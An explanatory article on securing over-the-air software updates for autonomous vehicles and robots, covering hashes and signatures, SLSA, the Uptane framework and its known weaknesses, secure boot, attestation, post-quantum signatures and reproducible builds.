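# Secure software updates and supply-chain evidence for connected autonomous vehicles and robots

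## What does it mean for a deployed vehicle's software to be intact?

Autonomous vehicles, drones and mobile robots depend on software for nearly everything they do, including interpreting camera images, choosing a path and braking. Many firms contribute to this software, and the manufacturer keeps changing it after the sale through over-the-air updates, which reach the vehicle over a network. The engineers who reviewed and tested a release cannot see the copy running in a particular car six months later. Getting the software to that car involves build servers, signing keys, distribution servers, mobile networks and the car's own computers, and a mistake or an attack at any of these points can change it.

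The software supply chain is everyone and everything that contributes to a program, from source code and libraries to build servers and delivery. Securing it means keeping out unauthorised changes and keeping records that let others, such as a regulator or an accident investigator, check that the program running on a vehicle is the approved one.

### What is installed

A car contains many electronic control units (ECUs), each a computer with its own software. The simplest run just firmware, a small fixed program that might only control a brake valve. The large computer that does the driving needs an operating system and a layer of middleware above it, which carries messages between programs. Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses a middleware called ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System). ROS 2 is also common in robots, so a flaw in it can affect them as well as cars. Apollo, the driving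 system that the Chinese company Baidu publishes, has its own middleware. The driving code runs on top of the middleware. It detects objects, locates the vehicle, predicts what others will do, plans a path and controls the steering and speed.

*Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) traces the parts of an autonomous vehicle's software to open-source libraries, commercial modules such as mapping and localisation services, and code that manufacturers write in-house. It also counts the tools that build and test the software, the update channels and the supporting cloud services as part of the supply chain.

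Much of what is installed is data. Model weights are numbers a neural network learned in training, and they determine whether a shape in the road is classified as a pedestrian. Maps hold lanes and traffic lights. Calibration values record where each camera and laser scanner sits on the body, and settings switch functions on and off or fix their limits. A wrong calibration value can shift every detected object sideways even when the code is unchanged. *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), which sets conditions for approving vehicles that accept software updates, defines software as "digital data and instruction" and treats a change of configuration parameters as part of an update. On a plain reading, this covers weights, maps and calibration values wherever they belong to a control system. The configuration baseline is the approved set of exact versions of all these things.

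### Hashes and signatures

Nobody can compare gigabytes of software by eye, so nearly every check in this field relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. For a file containing only the word "hello", the hash begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes one bit of the file, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if two people's hashes match, they can assume their files are identical.

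A matching hash doesn't show who approved a file, and an attacker who can replace a file on a server can usually replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature, a value made with a secret key, lets others check who approved the file and that it is unaltered. In a toy version of RSA, a long-established signature method, suppose the hash of an update is 4. The manufacturer has published the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign the update, it raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The vehicle receives the update and the 16. It raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash it computed from the file. If someone had altered the file so that its hash became 5, the two numbers would not have matched and the vehicle would have refused the update.

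Anyone can work out the secret 7 here, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which today's computers cannot factor in any useful time. Even with keys this large, a valid signature shows only that someone with access to the secret key signed a file with this hash, not that they had permission or chose the right file.

### From source to running vehicle

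Software can change after its source code is scanned and tested, so a vehicle may run something other than what was checked. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source to finished program, is based on the premise that a weakness at any link in that chain undermines confidence that the code being run is the code that was scanned. A release passes through six steps: source, build, signing, delivery, installation and running.

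Programmers keep source code in a repository that stores every revision. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives the example of an engineer who unknowingly submits a feature with a critical flaw on a code path that no test covers, although the company requires high test coverage. An attacker might instead get approval for a harmless change and then edit it before it enters the repository. A signed log that ties each approval to one exact revision would reveal the edit, and stored test results would reveal the missing coverage. SLSA acknowledges that the log can't reveal a reviewer who approves without reading or two colleagues who collude, because both produce the same entries as an honest review.

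The build turns source into a binary program that a processor can run. An engineer can build from the wrong branch of the repository, or use a debugging configuration instead of the release one. Attackers can also attack the build server itself, as they did at the software company SolarWinds. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* reports that an implant there added malicious behaviour during each build. The useful record is a provenance attestation, a signed statement of how, where and from what the software was built. A checker compares the source location, branch and settings in the statement with the expected ones and rejects the build if they differ.

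At the signing step, the manufacturer adds its digital signature to a file. People sometimes sign or release the wrong file. In November 2023 the carmaker Rivian sent out "the wrong build with the wrong security certificates", according to a company statement quoted by InsideEVs. Certificates are files that tie a key to its owner. An attacker can cause a similar problem by stealing the signing key. In the threat list of UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE) includes compromised supplier keys and software that someone manipulated before an otherwise intact update process began. In both cases every signature check in the vehicle succeeds. A log of each signing, with the hash, the key and the time, can reveal the problem when it is compared with a separately kept list of approved releases.

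*Securing Automotive Software Supply Chains* (Moore, Yelgundhalli and Cappos, 2024) distinguishes the owners of the update repository, the people who upload files to it, and the "directors" who decide which vehicle gets which file. A director can assign a release to vehicles with the wrong hardware. An attacker who cannot forge a signature can still send an old release that was properly signed at the time, restoring a vulnerability the manufacturer has since fixed (a rollback attack), or withhold new releases so that the vehicle never learns of them (a freeze attack). For this reason, *The "4W+1H" of Software Supply Chain Security Checklist for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) lists the detection of such attacks separately from signature verification. A signed, dated list of current versions and a log of what the servers offered each vehicle help detect these problems.

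Then the vehicle has to install what it received, often on several ECUs. A dropped connection or a flat battery can leave some ECUs on the new version and others on the old. Owners also skip updates, and Ford notes that a vehicle far behind may need several downloads to catch up. An attacker with physical access can bypass the network by using the diagnostic port or a workshop tool. Installation reports from each ECU can reveal these problems, provided the attacker cannot falsify the reports. Ford's dealers, for instance, check whether a recall update is already installed by looking up the vehicle in a verification form, according to a bulletin published by NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator.

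Rivian used update completion data to identify the 1,463 vehicles affected by its 2023 update mistake, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2024). Yet Rivian's software head told Electrek that the update hung before it could complete, so an entry in the completion data evidently did not mean that the installation had worked.

Finally the ECU loads the files and runs them. A failing memory chip can corrupt a file after a perfect installation, and some ECUs fall back to an older stored copy when a new one fails to start. UNECE's list also includes falsified configuration parameters, such as brake data or the threshold at which an airbag fires. To detect these changes, an ECU can compute hashes of its program and settings each time it starts, sign them with a key locked in its hardware and send them to the manufacturer.

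### Integrity, safety and known vulnerabilities

Software has integrity if only people authorised to change it have done so, and only in the way they approved. The second condition is needed to cover mistakes like Rivian's, in which authorised staff sent a build they had not meant to send. SLSA describes integrity as protection against tampering or unauthorised modification at any stage, and on a narrow reading Rivian's mistake would meet that definition because no intruder was involved. Moore and colleagues set a goal that covers such accidents by requiring that everyone perform each step as the people responsible for the supply chain laid down, and that the vehicle install the update intended for it.

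Software can have complete integrity and still be unsafe. If an engineer's untested feature gets through review, the build server compiles it faithfully, the manufacturer signs it and every car installs an exact copy. A neural network that fails to recognise people in wheelchairs can have the correct hash on every vehicle. Integrity checks confirm that a vehicle has the software that was approved, whether or not it should have been approved. They also don't protect against a manufacturer who means harm. For that threat, SLSA says the buyer must have some other basis for trust, such as the firm's legal exposure or an active community reading the code.

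Unaltered software can also contain publicly known vulnerabilities. Haque and colleagues scanned three open-source driving systems and found known vulnerabilities in 84 of the 1,532 components of Apollo, 10 of them critical and 35 of high severity. They found three vulnerabilities in openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and none in Autoware's core repository. These counts are weak evidence of how easily someone could take over a car. They describe the repositories at one moment, and a separate scan marked some of Apollo's flagged libraries as unused by its code. The critical examples that Haque and colleagues list are also JavaScript packages, whereas Apollo is mainly C++ and Python. Still, a downloaded copy of that version of Apollo would pass a bit-for-bit integrity check with all 84 vulnerable components present. It would fail the check if an owner patched one of them without permission,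 even though the patch would improve security.

### What makes a record good evidence

A record is most useful if it refers to the exact version installed. Anyone can attach a label such as "2023.42" to any file, whereas a hash matches only one file. *UN Regulation No. 156* requires manufacturers to have both a way to identify every software version uniquely and "integrity validation data", but it allows that data to be a checksum. Simple checksums catch random transmission errors, but an attacker can design a malicious file with the same checksum as the original. Detecting both errors and deliberate changes requires a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256.

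Good records are also hard to forge, which depends on who can write them. SLSA describes a build server on which the same machine compiles the program and writes the provenance attestation. An attacker who controls that machine can build from a malicious repository and write an attestation that names the official one. A separate, protected part of the system can prevent this by writing the attestation and signing it with a key that the compiling machine cannot access.

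A genuine record can also be out of date. The rollback attack works because the signature on old software remains valid. Certificates can mislead in the same way. Under *UN Regulation No. 156*, a manufacturer's certificate for its software update management system, the set of processes it must have for updates, lasts up to three years. The certificate covers those processes and does not show what software a given car is currently running.

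The hardest quality to achieve in a record is that someone other than its author can check it. Moore and colleagues found that in most cases outsiders cannot independently verify the information that supply-chain tools collect. They can verify only that the tool signed it, so they know where the information came from but must trust that it is true. Moore and colleagues propose running verifiers on several separate servers and having the vehicle confirm that all of them approved the update, so that one honest verifier is enough to stop a bad update. In a trial on embedded devices, the extra check on the device took 0.21 seconds, so processing time is a poor reason to omit it. However, if one company runs every server, the separation protects much better against intruders than against the company itself.

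### The claim and its parts

A manufacturer that vouches for its vehicles relies on the claim that the fleet runs the approved software. It usually vouches for them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim means that h(v, c) = a(v, c) for every vehicle v and component c, where h is the hash of what the component runs and a is the hash in that vehicle's configuration baseline. Calibration values have no single approved file, because every car's cameras sit slightly differently, so approval has to cover a procedure and a permitted range instead.

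The claim is too large to test in one go, but it breaks into one sub-claim for each step.

| Step | Sub-claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reviewers approved this exact revision and nobody changed it afterwards | Approved revision against the revision that entered the build |
| Build | The binary came from that revision by the approved build steps | Provenance attestation against expected values, or a second build against the first |
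| Signing | The manufacturer signed that binary on purpose | Signing log against the list of approved releases |
| Delivery | Each vehicle received the current release meant for it | Release offered against the dated list of current versions |
| Installation | Every ECU holds the complete release | Hashes reported by each ECU against the baseline |
| Running | The ECU runs those files with the approved settings | Hashes and settings read at start-up against the baseline |

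The middle of the chain, from the finished build to the installed file, is the easiest part to check because the hash should stay the same throughout. Linking source code to the binary is harder because they are different files with different hashes, so the link depends on a statement from the build system or on someone rebuilding the program. Checking a running program is also harder because it keeps changing its own working memory, and a hash taken at start-up covers only what the ECU loaded.

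The records for the six sub-claims are independent safeguards only if they depend on different people, keys and machines. Moore and colleagues assume an attacker who may control the update store, the director or the gateway to the vehicle, but never all three at once. A manufacturer that runs all three from one administrator account cannot rely on this assumption, and its records could all be false together.

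A claim that a fleet's software is intact can be true of some vehicles and false of others. Suppose that, of 10,000 vehicles, 9,700 report the approved hashes, 100 report something else, and 200 have not been in contact for a month. The claim is supported for 97 per cent of the fleet and false for 1 per cent. The state of the remaining 2 per cent is unknown, and those vehicles may well have missed the last update too.

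## How does a vehicle check that an update is genuine?

A manufacturer that signs all its updates with a single key has to choose between keeping that key online and keeping it offline. A fleet needs new signatures all the time, because cars with different hardware need different software and because a list of current versions is useful only if it is recent. To sign automatically, the manufacturer has to put the key on a server connected to the internet, where an intruder who takes over the server can sign anything for every car. If staff lock the key in a safe instead, it is much harder to steal, but they cannot sign instructions for thousands of cars a day. In both cases, recovering from a theft is difficult because the cars trust only that one key, so the thief can sign a replacement for it as easily as the manufacturer can.

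Attackers have broken into the software repositories of Apache, Debian, Fedora and GitHub, as Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for protecting repositories, divides signing duties among several keys, so someone who steals one key gains only limited power. Uptane adapts TUF to road vehicles. Its standard covers cars, trucks and motorcycles, and lists drones as a possible further use.

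### Four roles and two repositories

In Uptane, an image is a file of software for an ECU. Uptane's servers publish images with metadata, small signed files that describe the images. Four roles sign the metadata, each a person or machine with its own keys. The numbers of keys below are examples from Uptane's deployment guidance.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Keys at the image repository | Keys at the director repository |
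|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles and the number of signatures each role needs | Offline, 5 of 8 must sign | Offline, 5 of 8 must sign |
| Targets | The name, size and hashes of each image | Offline, 3 of 4 must sign | Online, one key |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Online or offline, 1 of 2 must sign | Online, one key |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot file | Online or offline, 1 of 2 must sign | Online, one key |

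With a threshold of 5 out of 8, a thief has to steal five root keys, while the manufacturer can lose three and still sign. Thresholds don't help with online keys, because an intruder on the server can use all of them at once. To replace keys, the root role issues a new root file signed with enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones. A car that missed several replacements can work through the root files in order.

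The image repository holds the images. People run it, using offline keys for the root and targets roles, and might change its contents once or twice a month. They can delegate part of the signing to suppliers. For example, they can authorize a brake supplier to sign only brake images, so someone who steals that supplier's key can't sign camera software with it.

The director repository automatically selects the versions each vehicle should install, using a private database of every vehicle, its ECUs and their keys. Each time a vehicle checks for updates, the director signs new metadata for it. The image repository's signature shows that the manufacturer or a supplier released a file, and the director's signature shows that a particular ECU should install it now.

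### One update from start to finish

Take an SUV with a driving computer, a camera ECU and a brake ECU. The driving computer is the primary ECU, which communicates with the servers. The camera and brake ECUs are secondary ECUs, which get their updates through it. Under the Uptane standard, an update goes as follows:

1. Each ECU signs a version report with its own key. The report gives the ECU's serial number, the name, length and hashes of its installed image, the latest time it could verify and any attack it detected. It also includes a counter or random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The primary combines the reports into a signed manifest and sends it to the director.
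2. The director compares the manifest with its database. It checks that no ECU is missing and that the signatures match the keys on file. Then it works out which images are compatible with one another and signs the instructions.
3. The primary obtains the time from a secure source. Uptane's guidance advises against GPS, because attackers can easily fake civilian GPS signals. The primary then downloads the director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files and checks them in that order. If they list nothing new, it normally stops here.
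4. Otherwise it checks the same four files from the image repository. For every image the director listed, it looks for an entry there with the same name, and it confirms that the length and hashes agree. Where the manufacturer includes them, it also compares the hardware type and the release counter, a number that rises with new releases of an image.
5. The primary downloads the images, computes their hashes, and passes images and metadata on to the secondaries.
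6. Each secondary makes its own checks before it installs anything, and then writes a new version report.

Checking the metadata from both repositories is called full verification, and every primary has to do it. It involves at least eight metadata files, which is too much work for some small ECUs. Uptane therefore lets secondaries use partial verification, in which they check the time and the director's targets file but nothing from the image repository. An ECU that cannot do even this may not receive over-the-air updates.

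Partial verification has a second drawback. An ECU that uses it normally doesn't process root files, so it has no secure way to learn that a key has been replaced. The manufacturer has to install a new image on the ECU instead.

### Rollback, freeze and mixed versions

Every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. An ECU rejects any file with a lower version number than the last one it accepted, so an attacker cannot replay old metadata. Someone who has stolen the director's keys can get around this by signing a new file that has a higher version number but lists an old image. The release counter guards against this. If the brake ECU runs an image with counter 7, it rejects one with counter 6, and the attacker can't raise the old image's counter in the image repository's metadata without the offline keys.

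Expiry dates limit freeze attacks, in which an attacker keeps sending genuine but outdated metadata. Uptane suggests that most of the director's files should expire after about a day. If an ECU keeps receiving the same files after they expire, it reports a possible attack instead of assuming that it is up to date, although it still doesn't get the update it needs.

Expiry dates work only if the ECU's clock is correct. Lorch and colleagues found that an attacker who controls the network connection can block the messages that carry the time. The ECU's clock then stays at the last time it received, and files that were valid at that time never expire. The Uptane standard does not clearly require an ECU to abandon the update when this happens, and the deployment guidance contradicts itself. One passage has the primary ECU continue without a new time, while another has every ECU skip to the final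 error report. Lorch and colleagues reported the problem, and the standards body had an open issue about it in 2024. Version 2.1.0, which Uptane lists as its latest release, still lets an ECU use "the most recent securely attested time". A manufacturer can fix this by having ECUs stop the update and raise an alarm when no valid time arrives.

Mixed-version attacks, which Uptane calls mix-and-match attacks, use images that are all genuine but don't work together. The snapshot file protects against them by listing which versions of the targets files belong together, and the timestamp file contains the snapshot file's hash. If an attacker combines Monday's brake metadata with Friday's release, the brake metadata won't match the version listed in Friday's snapshot.

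An attacker inside the car's network can more simply let the camera update through and block the one for the brakes. Both ECUs then behave correctly, but the car runs a combination of software versions that nobody tested. Lorch and colleagues found that this attack needs no stolen keys. Uptane leaves it to the manufacturer to ensure that either all images are installed or none are. Its guidance describes one solution, a two-phase commit, in which a gateway ECU confirms that every ECU is ready before ordering them all to switch. Without such a solution, the next version reports should reveal the mixture, but only after it has been installed.

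### When an attacker holds the director's keys

Suppose an intruder takes over the director and obtains its online keys for the targets, snapshot and timestamp roles. The root keys and all the image repository's keys are offline and safe. The intruder writes malicious brake software and signs a targets file to instruct the SUV's brake ECU to install it.

The driving computer verifies the director's signature, then searches the image repository's metadata for the same file. It finds no entry with that name and hash, so it rejects the update and doesn't pass the file on. A camera ECU with full verification would reject the file for the same reason.

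If the brake ECU uses partial verification, only the driving computer protects it, by refusing to forward the file. An intruder who can also send messages on the car's internal network, for example through the diagnostic port or another hacked ECU, can deliver the file directly. The director's signature is valid and the hash matches, so the brake ECU installs the file. Checking the hardware type and release counter doesn't help, because the intruder wrote those values too.

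| What the intruder orders | Primary, or secondary with full verification | Secondary with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | Rejects it | Accepts it if the intruder can reach the car's internal network |
| A genuine older image with a lower release counter | Rejects it | Accepts it if the intruder can reach the internal network |
| A genuine image for other hardware | Rejects it if the image repository's metadata lists hardware types | Accepts it if the intruder can reach the internal network |
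| A genuine image that clashes with the software on other ECUs | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| No update, although one exists | Accepts this | Accepts this |

The last two rows follow because only the director decides which images go together and when a car should have them, so the car has no other signature to check those decisions against.

Lorch and colleagues showed that an attacker who has the director's keys and access to the car's network can install arbitrary software on ECUs that use partial verification. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker would also need the image repository's targets keys. The director's keys are the easiest to steal because they have to be online. Manufacturers choose partial verification for ECUs with slow processors or little memory, but these ECUs may well control something dangerous. It would make more sense to choose by how much harm an ECU could do,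 and to pay for faster processors in ECUs that control the brakes.

Recovery is slow. The root role can replace the stolen keys, and ECUs that perform full verification can receive the new ones over the air. But Uptane still recommends bringing the vehicles to a dealer to inspect them and install new images on the ECUs that can't process the key replacement.

These checks don't help if the attacker inserted the malicious code before the supplier signed the image. Uptane does not cover attacks on the build, although its community has approved an extension called Scudo that adds signed records of the development steps. Uptane also excludes reprogramming through the diagnostic system. That exclusion may matter more than it seems, because *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), a study of automated threat analysis, found that flaws in network-facing software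 can give remote attackers access to diagnostic services that analysts often assume require a cable.

### How much the security analyses prove

Lorch and colleagues combined two kinds of proof software. One works out which messages an attacker can forge or replay, and the other searches for sequences of events that break a security requirement. They tested eight requirements in nine settings, ranging from no attacker to an attacker with nearly every key, and got an answer in 69 of the 72 cases. They rediscovered five known weaknesses and found six new ones. Two of the new weaknesses let an attacker replay an old vehicle manifest, so that the director worked from outdated information. Version 2.1 of the standard fixed both.

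These results are about the design on paper. Lorch and colleagues knew of no complete, freely available implementation that they could test. The version in Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that Toyota, Ford and Mercedes use, left out core parts of the standard, including some of the metadata checks. A manufacturer's statement that it uses Uptane is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested which checks its ECUs make. Kirk and colleagues ran such tests in 2023 on a hardware test bench with a reference implementation. They found that freeze attacks become possible when a developer omits the expiry checks, according to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025).

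Hagen and colleagues, of Chalmers University and Volvo, analysed another framework, UniSUF. They set out eight goals, including that nobody can alter the software, return a car to an earlier version or reuse one car's update file on another. They modelled the framework in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, and found that it meets its security goals. They also argued for one further goal, that every update eventually finishes, but did not prove it mechanically.

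The proof does not show that UniSUF is secure where Uptane is not. It assumes that every computer in the system can read the correct time and that an attacker can delay messages only for a limited period. These assumptions rule out the freeze attack on Uptane, in which the attacker blocks the time messages indefinitely. Hagen and colleagues also assume that the root certificate is trustworthy, whereas Lorch and colleagues gave their attackers stolen keys one set at a time. The Uptane results are therefore more useful to a manufacturer that wants to know what happens after a break-in.

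### Installing the update and starting it

Once an image has passed the checks, the ECU must install it in a way that leaves working software even if the update fails. Many larger ECUs have two storage slots for this. The ECU runs from slot A while it writes the new image to slot B, then tries B at the next start. If B starts and passes a self-test, the ECU keeps using it. Otherwise, it returns to A, which the update did not change. UN Regulation 156 allows either a return to the previous version or a safe state after a failed update.

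Small ECUs often have room for only one image, so they must overwrite their current software to install an update. Uptane recommends that they first save a copy of it elsewhere, for example on the primary. The ECU can then recover from a power cut during installation, provided the small program that loads images is still intact.

The checks during an update also don't cover later changes to the stored file. An attacker with a soldering iron or a workshop tool might write directly to the memory chip. Secure boot guards against this by checking signatures each time the ECU starts. Medam and Bruce (2026) describe the process in *Automotive HSMs*. The ECU first runs code that the manufacturer permanently fixed in its chip at the factory. This code checks the signature on the bootloader, the bootloader checks the operating system, and so on up to the driving program. If a signature is wrong, the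 ECU doesn't run that component.

The keys for these checks sit in a hardware security module (HSM), a protected part of the chip that other software cannot read. The best isolated HSMs have their own processor and memory, while the cheapest are mostly firmware on a shared processor and rely on the developer to configure them correctly. Medam and Bruce consider the cheapest more exposed to software flaws, particularly early in startup. Knowing that an ECU has secure boot is therefore not enough to judge how hard it would be to bypass.

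### Blocking old versions and returning to them

Signature checks at start-up don't stop an attacker from putting back an old, properly signed image. To prevent this, the chip can store a minimum version number that it can raise but never lower. The boot code does not run any image with a lower version number.

The same protection can make it harder for the manufacturer to return to an older version. If a new release is faulty, as Jeep's was in 2025, the quickest fix may be to reinstall the version from the week before.

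Even within a single ECU, it matters when the stored minimum version is raised. Suppose slot A holds version 8, slot B has just received version 9, and the minimum is 8. If the ECU raises the minimum to 9 immediately and version 9 then fails to start, the ECU will refuse version 8 as well and the car won't run. It should therefore raise the minimum only after version 9 has been shown to work. But some faults appear only after a week of driving. If the ECU waits a week, it can still return to version 8, but an attacker can also reinstall version 8, with all its vulnerabilities, during that time.

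Uptane blocks rollbacks by default and describes two ways to permit them. The manufacturer can keep the same release counter for every image, but then an attacker who steals the director's keys can roll back images just as easily as the manufacturer can. Uptane advises against this. The manufacturer can instead raise the counter whenever ECUs must not return to earlier images. Suppose versions 8 and 9 both have counter 5, and version 10 fixes a serious vulnerability and has counter 6. The director can move a car from 9 back to 8 on its own. To move it from 10 back to 9, the staff of the image repository must use their offline keys to re-sign version 9 with counter 6.

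That extra step is reasonable because it makes people consider whether the old vulnerability is worse than the new fault. Often neither version is acceptable, and it is safer to build a version 11 that combines the old behaviour with the security fix, though this takes time to test. Whichever policy a manufacturer picks, the minimum version stored in the chip has to follow the same rule as Uptane's counter. If the chip's minimum rises with every release but Uptane's counter rises only for security fixes, the car will download and install the older image, and the chip will then block it from starting.

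### What was sent and what is running

Secure boot protects the car but leaves no record that can be inspected remotely, so the manufacturer also needs remote attestation, in which a device reports what it is running in a form that others can check. When the ECU starts, it computes the hash of each component before running it and combines the hashes in order, using r(i) = H(r(i−1), h(i)), where H is a hash function, h(i) is the hash of component i and r(0) is zero. The manufacturer's server later sends the ECU a random number, and the ECU's protected hardware signs the final r together with that number. The server repeats the calculation with the hashes in the configuration baseline and compares the results.

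Because each r depends on all the earlier ones, a malicious program that starts late in the sequence cannot erase the record that it was loaded. The random number prevents the ECU from reusing an answer it saved before it was compromised.

A version report from Uptane looks similar but is weaker evidence. The ECU's ordinary software may write it, and the report describes the image in storage. Uptane's guidance acknowledges that attackers who control an ECU's key can send false reports. The different records support different conclusions:

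| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Metadata signed by the director | Which image the manufacturer's server told the ECU to install |
| Successful hash check after download | The ECU received that image |
| Version report | Which image the ECU says it has stored |
| Successful secure boot | The ECU started with software that someone with the signing key approved, in some permitted version |
| Remote attestation | Which software the ECU loaded when it last started |

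The hashes in an attestation are taken at start-up, so they stay correct even if an attacker exploits a flaw in the camera software later that day.

Attestation is also fairly uncommon in cars. Personal computers use a separate chip for it, called a trusted platform module, but Medam and Bruce report that the chip's cost, slow responses and poor fit with automotive safety requirements have limited its use in production ECUs. The volume of data is another obstacle. Some cars have more than 100 ECUs, and *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a proposal for hardware-based attestation during updates, points out that Uptane's manifest grows in proportion to their number. For most fleets, the best available record is therefore likely to be the version report, which manufacturers should describe as a report of what is stored.

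### Keys for a car that lasts twenty years

Cars stay in use for 10 to 20 years, according to Medam and Bruce, while the first boot code and the root keys in the chip often can't be changed after manufacture. A car sold in 2026 may therefore still rely on its original signature method in 2046. If that method is RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, as is usual, someone with a sufficiently large quantum computer could compute the secret key from the public one and sign updates for every car that trusts that key.

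Post-quantum signatures rely on mathematical problems that should withstand quantum computers. The main US standard for them, ML-DSA, is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, published it in August 2024. NIST's draft transition plan, IR 8547, proposes disallowing RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035, when many cars sold in 2026 will still be on the road.

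Staying with RSA is therefore risky for a carmaker. Building any single replacement permanently into a chip is also risky, because someone may later find a weakness in that method.

Uptane can switch to a new signature method fairly smoothly, because each key entry in its metadata names the method and a new root file can introduce keys of a new kind. The ECU first needs an update with code for the new method, signed with the old one, so the manufacturer has to send it while the old signatures are still safe. ECUs with partial verification are harder to switch, because they need a new image containing the new key and their processors may have difficulty with the calculation.

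ML-DSA signatures are also larger. The smallest version takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A message on a classic CAN bus, the network that connects many ECUs, carries at most 8 bytes, so sending one signature takes at least 303 messages instead of 8. That is tolerable for an occasional update but not for data that ECUs exchange many times a second.

The permanent boot code is the hardest part to change. Some chips have spare slots for root keys, which help if someone steals a key but not if the boot code can't verify the new kind of signature. For new chips, designers can use signatures that rely only on hash functions, not lattices. The smallest signature in SLH-DSA, the US standard for this type, is 7,856 bytes. The ECU reads the signature from its own memory at start-up, not over the bus, so the size matters much less.

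## Can outsiders show that the installed program matches its source code?

Signature checks in the vehicle can't reveal an attack on the build server, like the one at SolarWinds, because the manufacturer signs the program after the attacker has altered it. Reviewing the source code doesn't reveal the attack either, because that code is clean. Reading the binary rarely helps, because it consists of millions of machine instructions without the names and comments that make source code readable.

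An outsider can rebuild the program from the same source and compare the result with the installed file. This is useful only if two untampered builds produce identical files, and most software needs some work before its builds match. Much of that work comes from the Reproducible Builds project, which developers of Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, launched in 2015.

### Rebuilding a program and matching it

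Under the project's definition, given in *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026), a build is reproducible if any party with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate all the specified artifacts bit for bit. The software's authors or distributors specify these artifacts, which are the files the build is meant to produce, and decide which features of the environment have to be the same. A manufacturer that fixes only the compiler version therefore makes a stronger promise than one that also fixes the directory, the date and the number of processor cores. Outsiders should check that the list of artifacts includes everything the vehicle installs.

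A program is rebuildable if someone can still turn its source into a working program, even if the result doesn't match the original bit for bit. Even this can be difficult. Hassanshahi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reproducibility*, looked for the source of 1,198 popular Java packages and found the matching revision for about 80 per cent. They also cite an earlier study in which 44 of 100 Java packages failed to build, although their maintainers had set a fixed build date, which is usually a sign that they want reproducible builds.

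### Why two builds of the same source differ

If a program's start-up screen shows when it was built, two engineers who compile the same source code a minute apart will get files with different hashes. They can't tell from the hashes whether the difference is a harmless timestamp or a backdoor. Most known causes of such differences are as mundane as the timestamp.

| Cause | What gets into the file | Remedy |
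|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The time of the build, for example in the header of a compressed file | Give every tool the same fixed date, such as that of the last source change |
| File order | Files packed in whatever order the disk listed them | Sort the names before packing |
| Paths | The directory where the build ran, such as /home/anna/brakes | Use a fixed directory or store relative paths |
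| Parallelism | Results in the order that simultaneous jobs finished, or the number of processor cores | Sort the results and leave out the core count |
| Random values | Randomly chosen build identifiers or names | Compute them from the source or fix the random seed |

Many build tools now read the fixed date from an agreed setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. Developers look for the remaining causes of differences between builds by building software under deliberately unusual conditions. One tool, disorderfs, makes a disk list its files in an unusual order. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in July that the tool had gained another sorting option.

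It is less clear how common each cause is. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) counted 422 kinds of problem that developers had already diagnosed and documented, of which 30 per cent involved timestamps, 17 per cent randomness and 16 per cent paths. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) instead searched the differences in 86,317 packages that did not match. It found build dates in 14.8 per cent, and the four causes it could detect automatically explained only 19.7 per cent. A manufacturer that fixes everything in the table may therefore still have many mismatches to investigate by hand.

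Some differences come from techniques that make software faster. In profile-guided optimisation, the compiler arranges the code using measurements from a trial run of the program, which vary from run to run. A manufacturer that needs this speed in its driving software can save the measurements and treat them as part of the source.

### How an independent rebuilder checks a release

A rebuilder repeats a publisher's builds and announces whether the results match. Drexel and colleagues set one up at their university in Lucerne for Arch Linux, another Linux distribution. It works as follows:

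1. Every five minutes, the server looks for new packages in the official repository and downloads them.
2. It reads a record inside each package that lists the exact versions of the compiler, libraries and other tools used in the official build.
3. It installs those versions in a clean environment. If the distribution has since replaced them, it gets them from an archive.
4. It builds the package from source, following the official instructions.
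5. It compares the result with the official package. If they are identical, it marks the package as good and publishes an attestation. Otherwise it marks the package as bad and runs diffoscope, a program that unpacks both files layer by layer and shows where they differ.

A bad result can also mean that the build failed, so someone has to read the report before suspecting an attack. Drexel and colleagues investigated 16 mismatched packages related to Certbot, which obtains security certificates for websites. The build script had changed the required version of a library after the build machine had already installed a different version, so the official packages were not built according to their own instructions. This was not an attack, but the check had found a real discrepancy in security software. Another mismatch came from a timestamp in fwupd, the standard program for updating device firmware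 on Linux, and its developers quickly accepted a fix.

A refurbished desktop computer was enough for the routine checks once two larger virtual machines had worked through the initial backlog. However, building the largest packages takes at least 32 GB of memory.

### Rebuilders that fail together

Suppose an attacker has altered a release of brake software, and a vehicle will install it only if three rebuilders confirm that it matches the source. If each rebuilder independently has a 1 per cent chance of being under the attacker's control, the probability that all three confirm the altered file is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

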